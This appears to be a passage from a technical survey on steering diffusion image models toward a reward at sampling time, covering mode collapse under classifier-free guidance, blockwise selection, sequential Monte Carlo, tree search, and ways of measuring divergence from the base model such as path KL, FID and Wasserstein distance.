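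*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works out what guidance samples in a simplified model. The unprompted distribution is one Gaussian. The prompted distribution is a mixture of Gaussian clusters with the same covariance as the unprompted one, all equally far from its centre. Guidance multiplies each cluster's covariance and its distance from the unprompted centre by $\gamma$, as long as the covariance of the starting noise is also multiplied by $\gamma$. The real sampler starts from ordinary noise, which gives more weight to the central part of this enlarged distribution. The outputs therefore concentrate around the one that the sampler would produce from a starting noise of zero.

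Pfrommer and colleagues show that this concentration has a limit. Two guided runs never end closer together than their starting noises were, with distances measured relative to the spread within a cluster. Reward guidance has no such limit, and in the Gaussian example at $\lambda=3$, single-ending guidance brings two runs to within a twentieth of their starting distance.

They tested the prediction on the image model FLUX.2-klein with prompts that allow two kinds of picture, such as a subject facing left or right. For each prompt, they generated images from the same 512 starting noises at strengths $\gamma$ from 1 to 12, and a vision-language model labelled the images. To predict which kind would become more common, they used starting noise with its coarse structure removed, because noise of exactly zero gave broken images. In the five highlighted prompts, the predicted kind became more common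 as $\gamma$ rose, but the other kind did not disappear. They chose these five because they had the largest increases among prompts with a nearly even split, so the results illustrate the effect but don't measure its typical size.

The limit on collapse does not apply to reward guidance, because it depends on exaggerating the difference between two distributions whose clusters have the same width. Pfrommer and colleagues call the equal covariances unrealistic. The finding that guidance can change cluster proportions without following any tilted distribution applies more widely, as the two-cluster examples show for rewards. Classifier-free guidance also affects the base model used for comparisons. Dandapanthula and Boffi ran FLUX.1 at its standard guidance setting of 3.5, so their images without reward guidance already lack any variety lost at that setting. A KL divergence measured from that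 base model would not include this loss.

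## What changes when samples are selected during denoising?

Best-of-N finishes all $N$ samples before it uses the reward to choose one. A method that selects repeatedly during denoising can drop poor candidates early and use the remaining steps on variations of a good one. The reward gains and the divergences from the base model both add up over successive selections, so the total divergence can far exceed the $\log N$ nats that limit a single selection. The drawback is that these methods must score unfinished samples.

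### Blockwise selection

The simplest of these methods is CoDe, short for controlled denoising, which Singh and colleagues adapted from a decoding method for language models. It divides the $T$ denoising steps into blocks of $B$ steps and does the following in each block:

1. Make $N$ copies of the current noisy sample.
2. Run the base model on each copy for $B$ steps. Each copy receives its own fresh noise, so the copies drift apart.
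3. Compute the denoised estimate of each copy and evaluate the reward on it.
4. Keep the noisy sample whose estimate has the highest reward, and discard the rest.

With $B=T$, CoDe has only one block and is the same as best-of-N. With $B=1$, it selects after every step, which is how Singh and colleagues describe SVDD-PM, a concurrent method from another group. CoDe takes $NT$ denoising steps whatever the block size, the same as best-of-N, but it evaluates the reward $NT/B$ times instead of $N$ times. It needs no gradients, so it works with rewards that can't be differentiated, such as JPEG file size. But it needs a sampler that adds noise, because the copies would stay identical under a deterministic one.

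In the Gaussian example, best-of-N needs about two million draws to reach an average reward of 5. Repeated selection can reach it with far less computation. Suppose the sampler selects the best of four candidates in each of 24 blocks, and each block accounts for an equal share of the output's variance. Each block's random contribution then has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{24}$, or 0.204, and taking the best of four raises that contribution by 0.21 on average. Over 24 blocks the average reward reaches 5.04, using as much computation as four complete runs. The divergence from the base model is 12.8 nats, close to the minimum of 12.7 for that reward.

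This example is favourable because the denoised estimate gives the exact expected value of a linear reward. For other rewards, early scores can be nearly uninformative. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, trained a diffusion model on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians and found that its one-step estimates were essentially random at the highest noise levels. Selecting on such a score adds divergence without increasing the reward if the score favours a feature of the noisy sample that survives to the output but is unrelated to the final reward.

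### The ceiling on divergence

Within one block, CoDe applies best-of-N to the base model's possible continuations, so each selection adds at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$ nats. There are $T/B$ selections, and the chain rule for KL divergence adds them up:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{CoDe}\,\|\,p) \le \left(\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}\right)\frac{T}{B}.$$

The table evaluates this bound for settings that Singh and colleagues used with 500 denoising steps.

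| Method | $N$ | $B$ | Selections | Upper bound on KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 100 | 500 | 1 | 3.6 |
| CoDe | 40 | 5 | 100 | 271 |
| SVDD-PM | 40 | 1 | 500 | 1,357 |

The last two figures are upper bounds, and the true divergence can be far lower. No steering method can move the two-valued pixel of the earlier examples more than 0.69 nats from the base model, but the bound for CoDe is 271 nats. By the later blocks, all 40 candidates lead to the same pixel value, so choosing among them changes only the noise, which the remaining steps remove. The bound is so high because it measures how much selection changes the path through the noisy samples, and many different paths end at the same output.

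In other cases the bound is fairly tight. It gives 15.3 nats for the 24 blocks in the Gaussian example, where every selection permanently affects the output, and the true figure is 12.8. If the sampler selected the better of two candidates in each of 500 equally influential steps, the average reward would be 12.6 standard deviations above the base mean, at a divergence of about 80 nats. So with $B=1$, even $N=2$ can steer very strongly. The bound alone cannot distinguish this case from the pixel example. Singh and colleagues found the bound loose in their two-dimensional test, especially for SVDD-PM, and estimated the divergence from samples instead.

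A variant of CoDe starts from a partly noised reference image, such as a painting in the desired style, and runs only a fraction $\eta$ of the steps, so Singh and colleagues multiply the bound by $\eta$. This smaller bound accounts for the selections but not for the further departure from the base model caused by starting from a chosen image instead of pure noise.

### Why expected reward is the wrong score

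Singh and colleagues derive CoDe from an objective for a single denoising step. They maximise $\lambda$ times the gain in expected final reward, minus the KL divergence of that step. Writing $V(x_t)$ for the average reward if the base model finishes the sample from $x_t$, the solution is

$$\pi(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) \propto p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,e^{\lambda V(x_{t-1})}.$$

Each step is optimal on its own terms, but a chain of such steps does not generally sample from the tilted distribution.

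The problem appears even in a sampler with two steps. The first step picks a safe branch or a risky branch with equal probability. The safe branch always ends with reward 1, and the risky branch ends with reward 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both branches have an expected reward of 1, so the stepwise rule leaves the first choice at 50:50 for every $\lambda$. Half of the outputs therefore have reward 1, so the average reward cannot exceed 1.5. The tilted distribution at $\lambda=3$ already puts 91% of its probability on the output with reward 2, and its average reward is 1.91.

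If $\lambda$ is lowered until the tilted distribution has the same divergence as the stepwise rule, 0.34 nats, the tilted distribution still has a higher average reward, 1.56 compared with 1.50. Blockwise selection after every step is also limited to an average reward of 1.5, because all candidates tie at the first selection. Choosing the best of 10 finished outputs gives a reward of 2 in 94% of runs.

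The lookahead function gives the right first choice because it averages $e^{\lambda r}$ instead of $r$. At $\lambda=3$ it is $e^3\approx 20$ on the safe branch and $(1+e^6)/2\approx 202$ on the risky one, so the sampler takes the risky branch about ten times as often. In general, averaging in two stages gives $h(x_t)=\mathbb{E}[h(x_{t-1})\mid x_t]$. A step proportional to $p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,h(x_{t-1})$ therefore has the normalising constant $h(x_t)$, and in the product over all steps the intermediate factors cancel:

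$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\frac{h(x_{t-1})}{h(x_t)} = \frac{e^{\lambda r(x_0)}}{h(x_T)}\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t).$$

If the sampler's output is independent of its starting noise, $h(x_T)$ is constant and the outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly. If $V$ replaces $\frac1\lambda\log h$, each step's normalising constant is the average of $e^{\lambda V(x_{t-1})}$, which does not equal $e^{\lambda V(x_t)}$, so the factors do not cancel.

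The two scores give the same result when $\log h$ and $\lambda V$ differ by the same amount for every sample at a given noise level. This holds in the Gaussian example, which is one reason repeated selection did so well there. The results on best-of-N concern one selection by the true reward and don't extend to a chain of selections by an estimate of the expected reward. They therefore don't establish Singh and colleagues' claim that blockwise selection must be nearly optimal because it lies between two nearly optimal schemes.

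### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo can correct for poor intermediate scores, given enough samples. It runs $N$ noisy samples, called particles, in parallel. After a step, it weights each particle, then resamples by drawing $N$ particles from the current ones with probabilities proportional to their weights. Particles with high weights are copied several times, and many with low weights are dropped. The resampled particles continue denoising with equal weights.

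Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models Without Reward Over-Optimization*, combine this procedure with reward guidance in a method called DAS (Diffusion Alignment as Sampling). DAS aims at a different distribution for each noise level,

$$\pi_t(x_t) \propto p_t(x_t)\,e^{\lambda_t r(\hat x_0(x_t))},$$

with $\lambda_t$ rising from 0 at pure noise to the full $\lambda$ at the finished output. A guided step moves each particle using the gradient of the reward at the denoised estimate. With $m$ for the distribution of the guided step, the particle's weight is

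$$w = \frac{p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{m(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}\cdot\frac{e^{\lambda_{t-1}r(\hat x_0(x_{t-1}))}}{e^{\lambda_t r(\hat x_0(x_t))}}.$$

The first factor lowers the weight of a particle that guidance has moved to a region the base model rarely samples. The second raises the weight only for an improvement in estimated reward since the previous step. When the weights are multiplied along a whole path, the first factors undo the effect of guidance and the second factors reduce to $e^{\lambda r(x_0)}$, because $\lambda_T=0$ and the last denoised estimate is the output itself. Errors in the intermediate estimates therefore cancel from the total weight, but they still make the individual weights uneven, which raises the number of particles needed.

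Increasing $\lambda_t$ gradually, which is known as tempering, keeps the weights more even and gives the reward little influence early in denoising, when the denoised estimate is least reliable. Kim and colleagues let the fraction $\lambda_t/\lambda$ grow as $(1+\gamma)^k-1$ after $k$ steps, up to a maximum of 1. With $\gamma=0.008$, the fraction is 0.43 after 45 steps and reaches 1 after about 90.

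Under regularity conditions, Kim and colleagues prove that the particles' averages converge to those of the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) restates this result for the weighted particles and uses it to steer a model away from unwanted outputs. No method that relies on guidance with a fixed, imperfect estimate of $h$ has such a guarantee. Kim and colleagues also prove that tempering never raises their upper bound on the variance of these averages, but this doesn't prove that tempering always reduces the variance itself.

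Neither result specifies how many particles are enough, but the Gaussian example suggests why many stages help. Weighting finished samples by $e^{\lambda r}$ at $\lambda=5$ produces weights whose relative variance is about 72 billion. If the sampler spread the same weighting over 25 equal stages, using the exact lookahead function, the relative variance would be 1.7 at each stage, and these would sum to 43. The reduction is smaller with estimated scores.

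Feynman–Kac steering is a version of sequential Monte Carlo that leaves the base model's steps unchanged, so $m=p$ and it needs no gradients. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* uses it as a baseline with the settings recommended for text-to-image models, including five evenly spaced resampling steps and $\lambda=10$. Users often return only the highest-reward particle from a run. This adds a best-of-N selection on top of the resampling, so the convergence guarantee does not apply to the returned image.

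### Why a few particles become copies of one ancestor

Repeated resampling can leave every particle descended from a single ancestor, which is called particle collapse. Resampling can remove a line of descent but never restores one, so the number of surviving ancestors can only fall. This happens by chance even when the weights are equal. If four particles have equal weights at every resampling, each has a 32% chance of leaving no copy the first time, and all four descend from a single ancestor after 5.8 resamplings on average. Unequal weights speed this up. If one particle has 90% of the weight, a single resampling produces four copies of it 66% of the time.

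DAS uses adaptive resampling, which skips the resampling step while the weights are reasonably even, so that particles aren't lost by chance alone. Adaptive resampling can't prevent collapse when one particle's score is much higher than the others, as happens with a large $\lambda$ or an erratic estimate. Jain and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to both uneven weights and inaccurate scores.

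If the sampler adds fresh noise, the copies become different from one another, but they still share whatever was fixed before the copying, which by the middle of denoising includes the picture's layout. If the sampler is deterministic, they finish as the same image. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* points out that collapse also harms a user who wants only one picture, because the final choice is then among near-duplicates and a larger $N$ brings little benefit.

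The convergence theorem doesn't rule any of this out. With a very large population, many ancestors survive and the particles represent the tilted distribution well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee variety with only four particles. Repeating the whole procedure from new noise gives independent outputs, but each output requires its own population.

### Tree search

Diffusion Tree Sampling reuses reward information from earlier runs. It stores noisy samples as the nodes of a tree, with denoising steps as branches, and grows the tree one run at a time. Each run starts at the root and moves down by picking among the stored children with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda v}$, where $v$ is the current estimate of $\frac1\lambda\log h$ for that child. At a node with room for another child, it draws a new one from the base model, denoises it to the end and evaluates the reward on the finished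 output. It then works back up the path, setting each parent's $e^{\lambda v}$ to the average over its children. In the two-step example, the risky branch would get an estimate of 1.77 once the tree contained both of its endings equally often, and the safe branch would get 1. Jain and colleagues prove that for a bounded reward the outputs converge to the tilted distribution as the number of runs grows. The estimates improve with every run, but the runs are harder to carry out in parallel because they depend on one another. A small tree also returns the same outputs repeatedly. A related version, Diffusion Tree Search, looks for a single good output instead of sampling. It always follows the child with the highest sum of its estimate and a bonus for rarely visited branches.

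### Best-of-N Guidance

Best-of-N Guidance, a method from October 2026, uses selection to steer without copying or deleting anything. It runs $N$ particles from independent starting noise. At a few chosen steps it computes every particle's denoised estimate and finds the one with the highest reward, $\hat x_0^{\,\text{lead}}$. The leading particle continues as usual. Every other particle $i$ receives an addition to its score,

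$$\frac{s}{\sigma_t^2}\left(\hat x_0^{\,\text{lead}} - \hat x_0^{\,i}\right),$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the noise level in a notation that writes a noisy sample as the clean one plus noise, $x_t = x_0+\sigma_t\varepsilon$. With guidance scale $s=1$, the particle behaves for that step as though its own denoised estimate were the leader's. The reward needs no gradient, and the denoising network runs no extra times.

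The formula comes from exact guidance. In the same notation, Tweedie's formula gives the base model's score as $(\hat x_0(x_t)-x_t)/\sigma_t^2$. It also applies to the tilted distribution, whose score is $(m_\lambda(x_t)-x_t)/\sigma_t^2$, where $m_\lambda(x_t)$ is the average of the clean outputs reachable from $x_t$ with each one weighted by $e^{\lambda r}$. Exact guidance is the difference between the two scores:

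$$\nabla\log h(x_t) = \frac{m_\lambda(x_t)-\hat x_0(x_t)}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

A sampler can estimate $m_\lambda$ from candidate outputs $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(n)}$ drawn from any suitable distribution $g$. It takes their weighted average, with weights proportional to

$$\frac{p(x^{(j)}\mid x_t)}{g(x^{(j)})}\,e^{\lambda r(x^{(j)})}.$$

As $\lambda$ grows with the candidates fixed, the exponential outweighs the fraction, and all the weight goes to the candidate with the highest reward. If the candidates are the particles' own denoised estimates, the weighted average in this limit becomes $\hat x_0^{\,\text{lead}}$, and the guidance becomes the leader's pull at $s=1$.

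This limit removes the KL penalty, so the target concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward. It also removes the factor $p(x^{(j)}\mid x_t)$, which measures whether the base model could plausibly reach that candidate from this particle. Without this factor, a particle on its way to a left-facing cat is pulled at full strength toward a right-facing one. The paper also tests a softer version that keeps the factor and a finite $\lambda$. At $\lambda=100$ it hardly changed the average reward, and clear gains appeared only at 1,000 and above, which suggests that the factor strongly limits the pull of one particle toward another's picture. Even this version is not exact, because the candidates are averages instead of real outputs, and particles that have already been pulled no longer follow the base distribution.

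Hard selection reduces variety by pulling the particles together. With a deterministic sampler and $s=1$, all the particles move toward the same point at a guided step, so the gap between any two shrinks in proportion to the noise level. Guidance that begins at noise level $\sigma_a$ and stops at $\sigma_b$ multiplies each gap by $\sigma_b/\sigma_a$. If it continued until the noise vanished, it would merge all the particles into one image. This calculation holds even when the leader changes, as it did in about 27% of the transitions that the paper tracked.

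In practice, the method restrains guidance by applying it for only a few steps. The main experiments use at most four, with a larger scale, such as $s=6$ for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A scale above 1 sets a target beyond the leader's estimate, but a single step covers only a small part of the distance. In the paper's measurements at $s=1$, the average distance between four images fell, as expected, from 0.32 to 0.12 as the number of guided steps rose from 4 to 35. Because the particles influence one another, they are not independent draws from the base model. The formula $\log N-(N-1)/N$ therefore does not give the divergence of the best one, and the method has no KL bound like CoDe's.

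### Lookahead samples

LiDAR applies the same weighted average to separate candidates and keeps $\lambda$ finite. According to *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, it first generates $n$ lookahead samples from the base model, using only a few denoising steps for each, and scores them. A typical setting is 50 samples with five steps each. It then reuses this pool at every guided step. Because the candidates come from the base distribution, Bayes' rule simplifies their weights to

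$$p(x_t\mid x^{(j)})\,e^{\lambda r(x^{(j)})},$$

where the first factor is the Gaussian density of the noise and is easy to compute. A lookahead sample therefore matters only to the extent that the current noisy sample could have come from it. The particles don't affect one another, so the method has no leader and no shared target that would draw them together. If the lookahead samples were exact draws from the base model, the estimate of $m_\lambda$ would become exact as $n$ grew.

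With a limited pool, though, this form of guidance can't go beyond the samples in the pool. Adding it to the base model's score at full strength cancels $\hat x_0(x_t)$ and leaves $(\hat m-x_t)/\sigma_t^2$, where $\hat m$ is the weighted average of the lookahead samples. This is the score for a distribution over only the $n$ lookahead samples, each with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. A sampler that followed it through the last step would return one of those samples, with the same probabilities as soft best-of-N. To produce anything new, the sampler has to weaken the guidance or stop it early, so that the base model finishes the sample.

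## How is closeness to the base model measured when KL divergence cannot be computed?

Image experiments usually report a substitute for the KL divergence, because computing it requires the probability density of finished images under both the steered sampler and the base model. A diffusion model generates images without calculating these densities. The density of one image is an integral over every sequence of noisy samples that could produce it, and in Stable Diffusion each noisy sample has 16,384 coordinates. Singh and colleagues call the KL calculation intractable for images, and *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (2025) notes that the KL term in the usual objective cannot be computed directly.

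Best-of-$N$ and deterministic samplers are partial exceptions. The KL divergence of best-of-$N$ can be calculated from $N$ alone if the scores have no ties. A deterministic sampler maps each starting noise to one output, so the change-of-variables formula gives the output's density from the noise's density and how much the sampler stretches space. With reward guidance, calculating this stretching exactly requires second derivatives of the reward at every step.

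KL divergence is also hard to estimate by comparing samples when steering is strong. If the steered outputs are 13.5 nats from the base model, outputs like them appear about once in 730,000 samples from the base model. A thousand such samples would probably contain none, so any estimate depends on an assumption about how fast the base density falls off beyond the samples.

Another route uses scores instead of densities. *Unsupervised Detection of Distribution Shift in Inverse Problems using Diffusion Models* (2025) writes the KL divergence between two image distributions as an integral over noise levels. With $q_\sigma$ and $p_\sigma$ for the distributions after adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the integral is

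$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \int_0^\infty \sigma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\sigma}\big\|\nabla\log q_\sigma(x) - \nabla\log p_\sigma(x)\big\|^2 d\sigma.$$

The base model supplies $\nabla\log p_\sigma$, but the guided sampler supplies $\nabla\log q_\sigma$ only if its guidance is exact. Otherwise, estimating $\nabla\log q_\sigma$ would require training a separate diffusion model on the steered outputs for each guidance scale.

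### Fitting one Gaussian to each model

In their two-dimensional test, Singh and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from the base model and 1,000 from the steered one, and treated each set as a single Gaussian. With means $\mu_p,\mu_q$ and covariances $\Sigma_p,\Sigma_q$ in $d$ dimensions, the divergence is then

$$\frac12\left[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_p^{-1}\Sigma_q) + (\mu_q-\mu_p)^\top\Sigma_p^{-1}(\mu_q-\mu_p) - d + \log\frac{\det\Sigma_p}{\det\Sigma_q}\right].$$

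Their base distribution is a mixture of three Gaussians centred at (5, 3), (3, 7) and (7, 7), each with standard deviation 2. These clusters overlap, so a single Gaussian describes the mixture tolerably well. If the clusters have equal weights and steering keeps only the one at (5, 3), the formula gives 0.61 nats, while the true value is about 0.58. The error is larger far from the data. The main experiment places the highest reward at (14, 3), where the fitted Gaussian has about seven times the density of the real mixture. The formula therefore underestimates the divergence by about 2 nats for samples packed tightly around that point.

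When the base model's outputs form well-separated clusters, the estimate can be far too high or far too low. Suppose there are two equally likely clusters at $-5$ and 5, each with variance 1. A sampler that keeps only the cluster at 5 has a true divergence of 0.69 nats, but the fitted Gaussians give 1.63. A sampler that draws from a single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 26 produces many outputs between the clusters, where the base model almost never generates any. Its true divergence is 3.7 nats, but the fitted value is zero because its mean and variance match the base model's.

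Best-of-N can be used to test any such estimator because its true divergence is known. In the earlier Gaussian example, fitting a Gaussian to the outputs of best-of-100 gives 3.58 nats, close to the correct 3.62. This method does not work for images, because a covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 images has zero variance in most of the 16,384 directions, so the formula gives infinity.

### Upper bounds plotted as divergences

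Singh and colleagues plot reward against "KL divergence" for compressible images generated from a reference picture, but the horizontal axis almost certainly shows upper bounds on the divergence. For images, their appendix on estimating the divergence gives only the selection bounds for CoDe, SVDD-PM and best-of-N. With the settings they list as best for this experiment, the bound is 217 nats for CoDe ($N=40$, $B=5$) and 436 for SVDD-PM ($N=7$), which is consistent with their description of CoDe's divergence as less than half of SVDD-PM's.

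The bound depends only on $N$, the block size and the number of denoising steps, so it would be the same for another prompt, another base model or a reward that scored images at random. Plotting reward against the bound shows how much reward each method gained for a given amount of selection, but it can't show which method stayed closer to the base model. For example, true divergences of 200 nats for CoDe and 50 for SVDD-PM would satisfy both bounds.

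The bound for best-of-N is nearly exact when ties are rare, but the bounds for repeated selection can be far too high, so comparing the two by their bounds tends to make repeated selection look worse than it is. The bounds also leave out the effect of starting from a reference picture. SDEdit, an image-editing method, starts from the same partly noised picture and never selects, so its selection bound would be zero. Yet its FID, a feature-based distance, was 2.19 times that of the ordinary base model.

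### Adding up the steering along the path

For a guided sampler that adds noise, the divergence of the whole denoising path is easy to calculate. If guidance shifts the mean of a step with variance $\sigma_t^2$ by $\delta_t$, the earlier formula for two Gaussians gives $\|\delta_t\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$ for that step, and the chain rule adds up the steps:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \frac{\|\delta_t\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right].$$

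The average is over guided runs. In continuous time, guidance $g_t$ acting for a short interval $dt$ shifts the mean by $g_t\,dt$, while the noise has variance $\sigma_t^2\,dt$. The contribution is therefore $\|g_t\|^2dt/(2\sigma_t^2)$, and the sum becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}} = \mathbb{E}\int \frac{\|g_t\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\,dt.$$

This follows from Girsanov's theorem, which gives the probability ratio between two random processes with the same noise but different drifts. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the integral as a guidance budget. The final image is part of the path, so by the data processing inequality its divergence can't exceed the path's.

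The sampler already computes every guidance term, so recording the path KL takes almost no extra computation. *Learning to Assimilate* (2025) uses the discrete sum as a training penalty for a controlled diffusion model, calling it a "computable surrogate for the intractable marginal KL". Few experiments with inference-time guidance seem to report it, but *DPAC* (2025), which steers sampling toward adversarial goals such as misleading a classifier, uses it as its measure of distortion.

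Theory sometimes gives the divergence, or an upper bound on it, without any measurement. *Steepest Guidance* follows the gradient of the expected final reward, scaled by $\lambda\sigma_t^2$. In the ideal form of this method, the path KL is exactly $\lambda/2$ times the gain in average reward. For guidance toward a label $c$, *Adaptive Diffusion Guidance via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) proves that the final divergence from the ordinary label-conditioned model is at most $-C\log p(c)$ if the guidance weight never exceeds $C$ and the data are bounded. For a label that applies to one image in a thousand and a maximum weight of 5, the bound is 34.5 nats.

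Path KL equals the final divergence when guidance is exact, but otherwise it can be much larger. If guidance pushes a sample left and later undoes the push, both pushes add to path KL even though the output stays the same. Random errors in the guidance also increase it. When a sampler estimates guidance by simulating a few endings at each step, the errors largely cancel in the sample's position over many small steps, but path KL adds up their squares, which do not cancel.

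The calculation fails if steering changes the noise variance. *Steepest Guidance* has a regularised variant that multiplies this variance by $1+2\lambda/\eta$, where $1/\eta$ is the penalty for each nat of final divergence. With a multiplier of 1.5, the change of variance alone adds about 770 nats per step in 16,384 dimensions. As sampling is divided into more and smaller steps, the path KL grows without limit, even if the distribution of final images barely changes.

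Deterministic samplers add no noise, so $\sigma_t=0$ and any guidance makes the path KL infinite. From a given noisy sample, the base sampler can move to only one place, and the guided sampler moves somewhere else. The final distributions may still overlap heavily. For example, a deterministic sampler can shift $N(0,1)$ to $N(1,1)$, and the KL divergence between these is only 0.5 nats. The guided samplers that Dandapanthula and Boffi analyse are deterministic. Many samplers that are otherwise random add no noise at the last step, so guidance at that step also makes the path KL infinite.

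### Distances between image features

Feature-based measures need only samples, so they work with any sampler. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, passes two sets of images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and fits a Gaussian to the 2,048 features it produces for each image. With means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$, the distance is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

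Like the fitted-Gaussian KL, FID is zero whenever the means and covariances match, whatever else differs. CMMD avoids the Gaussian assumption. It uses features from CLIP and a similarity function $k$ that falls from 1 toward 0 as two feature vectors move apart. Writing $a,a'$ for independent images from one set and $b,b'$ for images from the other, it estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)].$$

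The result is zero if members of different sets are as similar to each other as members of the same set. Once the sets are so far apart that $k(a,b)$ is almost zero, moving them further apart hardly changes the result.

*DPAC* bounds FID in terms of the path KL. The square root of FID is at most a constant times the square root of the path KL, plus an error for features that aren't Gaussian. The bound holds if the feature network is not too sensitive and the base distribution satisfies a transport inequality, which limits how far samples can move for a given divergence. The constant can be very large when the base distribution has distant clusters, in which case a low path KL guarantees little about FID.

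FID needs many images because a covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries. With too few images, FID is positive even for two sets from the same model. For sets of $n$ images, sampling error in the two means alone adds, on average, $2/n$ of the total feature variance, and error in the covariances adds more. Singh and colleagues generated 50 images for each combination of prompt and reference picture. At that size, error in the means adds an average of 4% of the total feature variance.

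Their results show signs of this problem. They scale FID so that the base model scores 1.0, but the base model's true distance from itself is zero, which can't be scaled to 1. The baseline must therefore include sampling error or a comparison with other images. In a test of steering toward rough coloured strokes, CoDe had an FID of 0.78, lower than the base model's own score, but its CMMD was 6.5 times the baseline. In the same test, DPS and best-of-N had almost equal FIDs, 1.04 and 1.05, but CMMDs of 14.0 and 4.5. Someone using only one of these measures could draw the wrong conclusion about which method changes the model more.

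The choice of feature network also matters. *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) steered a model's Inception features toward those of real data. FID fell from about 5.88 to 2.55 against the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and from 20.13 to 12.91 against the test images of FFHQ, a collection of faces. The setting that used the least compute, with guidance at only the last denoising step, scored best. An image's layout is settled by then, so FID can improve a lot from small changes that bring the image's Inception features closer to those of real data. Stronger guidance eventually distorted the images and raised FID again. These FIDs also measure distance from real data, so they fell as the sampler moved away from its base model. FID measures closeness to the base model only if the comparison set consists of base samples.

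Prompt-agreement scores measure how well an image matches its prompt, which steering can damage. CLIPScore compares CLIP's representations of the image and the prompt, and a falling score suggests that the requested content is disappearing. *Steepest Guidance* uses ImageReward in a similar role when steering images to be bluer, because the final KL is "not directly measurable". These scores rate one image at a time, so they can't detect a loss of variety. ImageReward can also rise as outputs move away from the base model, as happens when it is the reward.

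### Why KL divergence is a weak alarm for lost clusters

Even an exact KL divergence is a weak measure of variety. If steering removes a share $m$ of the base distribution and keeps the rest in proportion, as with the left-facing cats, the divergence is only $-\log(1-m)$. The table compares this with the divergence from shifting every coordinate of a Gaussian with 16,384 independent coordinates by the same amount.

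| Share of the base distribution lost | KL (nats) | Shift of every coordinate with the same KL (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.009 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.017 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.024 |

Losing half of the distribution raises the KL divergence by 0.69 nats, as much as moving each coordinate by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. An increase of that size would be impossible to notice in a divergence of 217 nats. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, is instead infinite if any cluster disappears completely, however small.

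Experiments should therefore report variety separately. One direct measure is the average similarity of two random outputs for the same prompt. In the cat example, removing the left-facing half raises the chance that two pictures face the same way from 50% to 100%. *Steepest Guidance* lists a version of this measure, Rao's quadratic entropy, among the objectives it can optimise. Where the clusters have names, counting them is clearer still. Pfrommer and colleagues did this by having a model label which way each subject faced. The spread within each cluster should also be reported separately, because distant clusters can keep total variance high even when the outputs within each cluster are bunched together.

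Steered samples can correctly have less variety than the base model, since the tilted distribution also favours high-reward clusters. For moderate $\lambda$, an experimenter can estimate each cluster's correct share by labelling a batch of base images by cluster and weighting each image by $e^{\lambda r}$. Mode collapse has occurred if, for example, a cluster with 30% of the tilted distribution is missing from the steered samples.

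### Wasserstein distance

KL divergence depends only on how probabilities change, regardless of how far apart the outputs are. Removing one of two equal clusters costs 0.69 nats whether their centres are 4 units apart or 40. The Wasserstein distance depends on how far samples would have to move. Its squared form is

$$W_2^2(q,p) = \min\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2,$$

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing samples $X$ from $q$ with samples $Y$ from $p$.

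Moitra and colleagues point out that neither measure is the obviously right one for closeness to the base model, and that the choice changes what steering should produce. In their example with clusters at $-2$ and 2, mentioned earlier, the clusters are equally likely, each has standard deviation 0.7, and the reward is $-0.15(x-2)^2$. With a KL penalty and $\lambda=1$, the tilted distribution puts 89% of its probability on the cluster near 2. With a penalty of 0.15 times the squared Wasserstein distance, each base sample $y$ moves to the point $x$ that maximises

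$$-0.15(x-2)^2 - 0.15(x-y)^2.$$

That point is halfway between $y$ and 2, or $1+y/2$. The figures below follow from these two solutions.

| | Where the samples are | Average reward | KL from base (nats) | Squared Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% near −2, 50% near 2 | −1.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Best with a KL penalty | 11% near −1.5, 89% near 2 | −0.26 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| Best with a Wasserstein penalty | 50% near 0, 50% near 2 | −0.32 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

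The average rewards are similar, but each solution is closer to the base model by its own measure and further away by the other. The Wasserstein solution keeps two equal groups, but half of its samples are in a region where the base density is about a thirtieth of its peak. For images, a point halfway between two good pictures may be a blend that resembles neither, so the KL solution is usually safer if the goal is to keep outputs realistic. The result also depends on how the distance between images is defined. Moving a picture sideways by a few pixels can change the pixel values a lot without changing what it shows, which is one reason to measure distance between features instead. FID does this by computing the squared Wasserstein distance between Gaussians fitted to the two sets of features.

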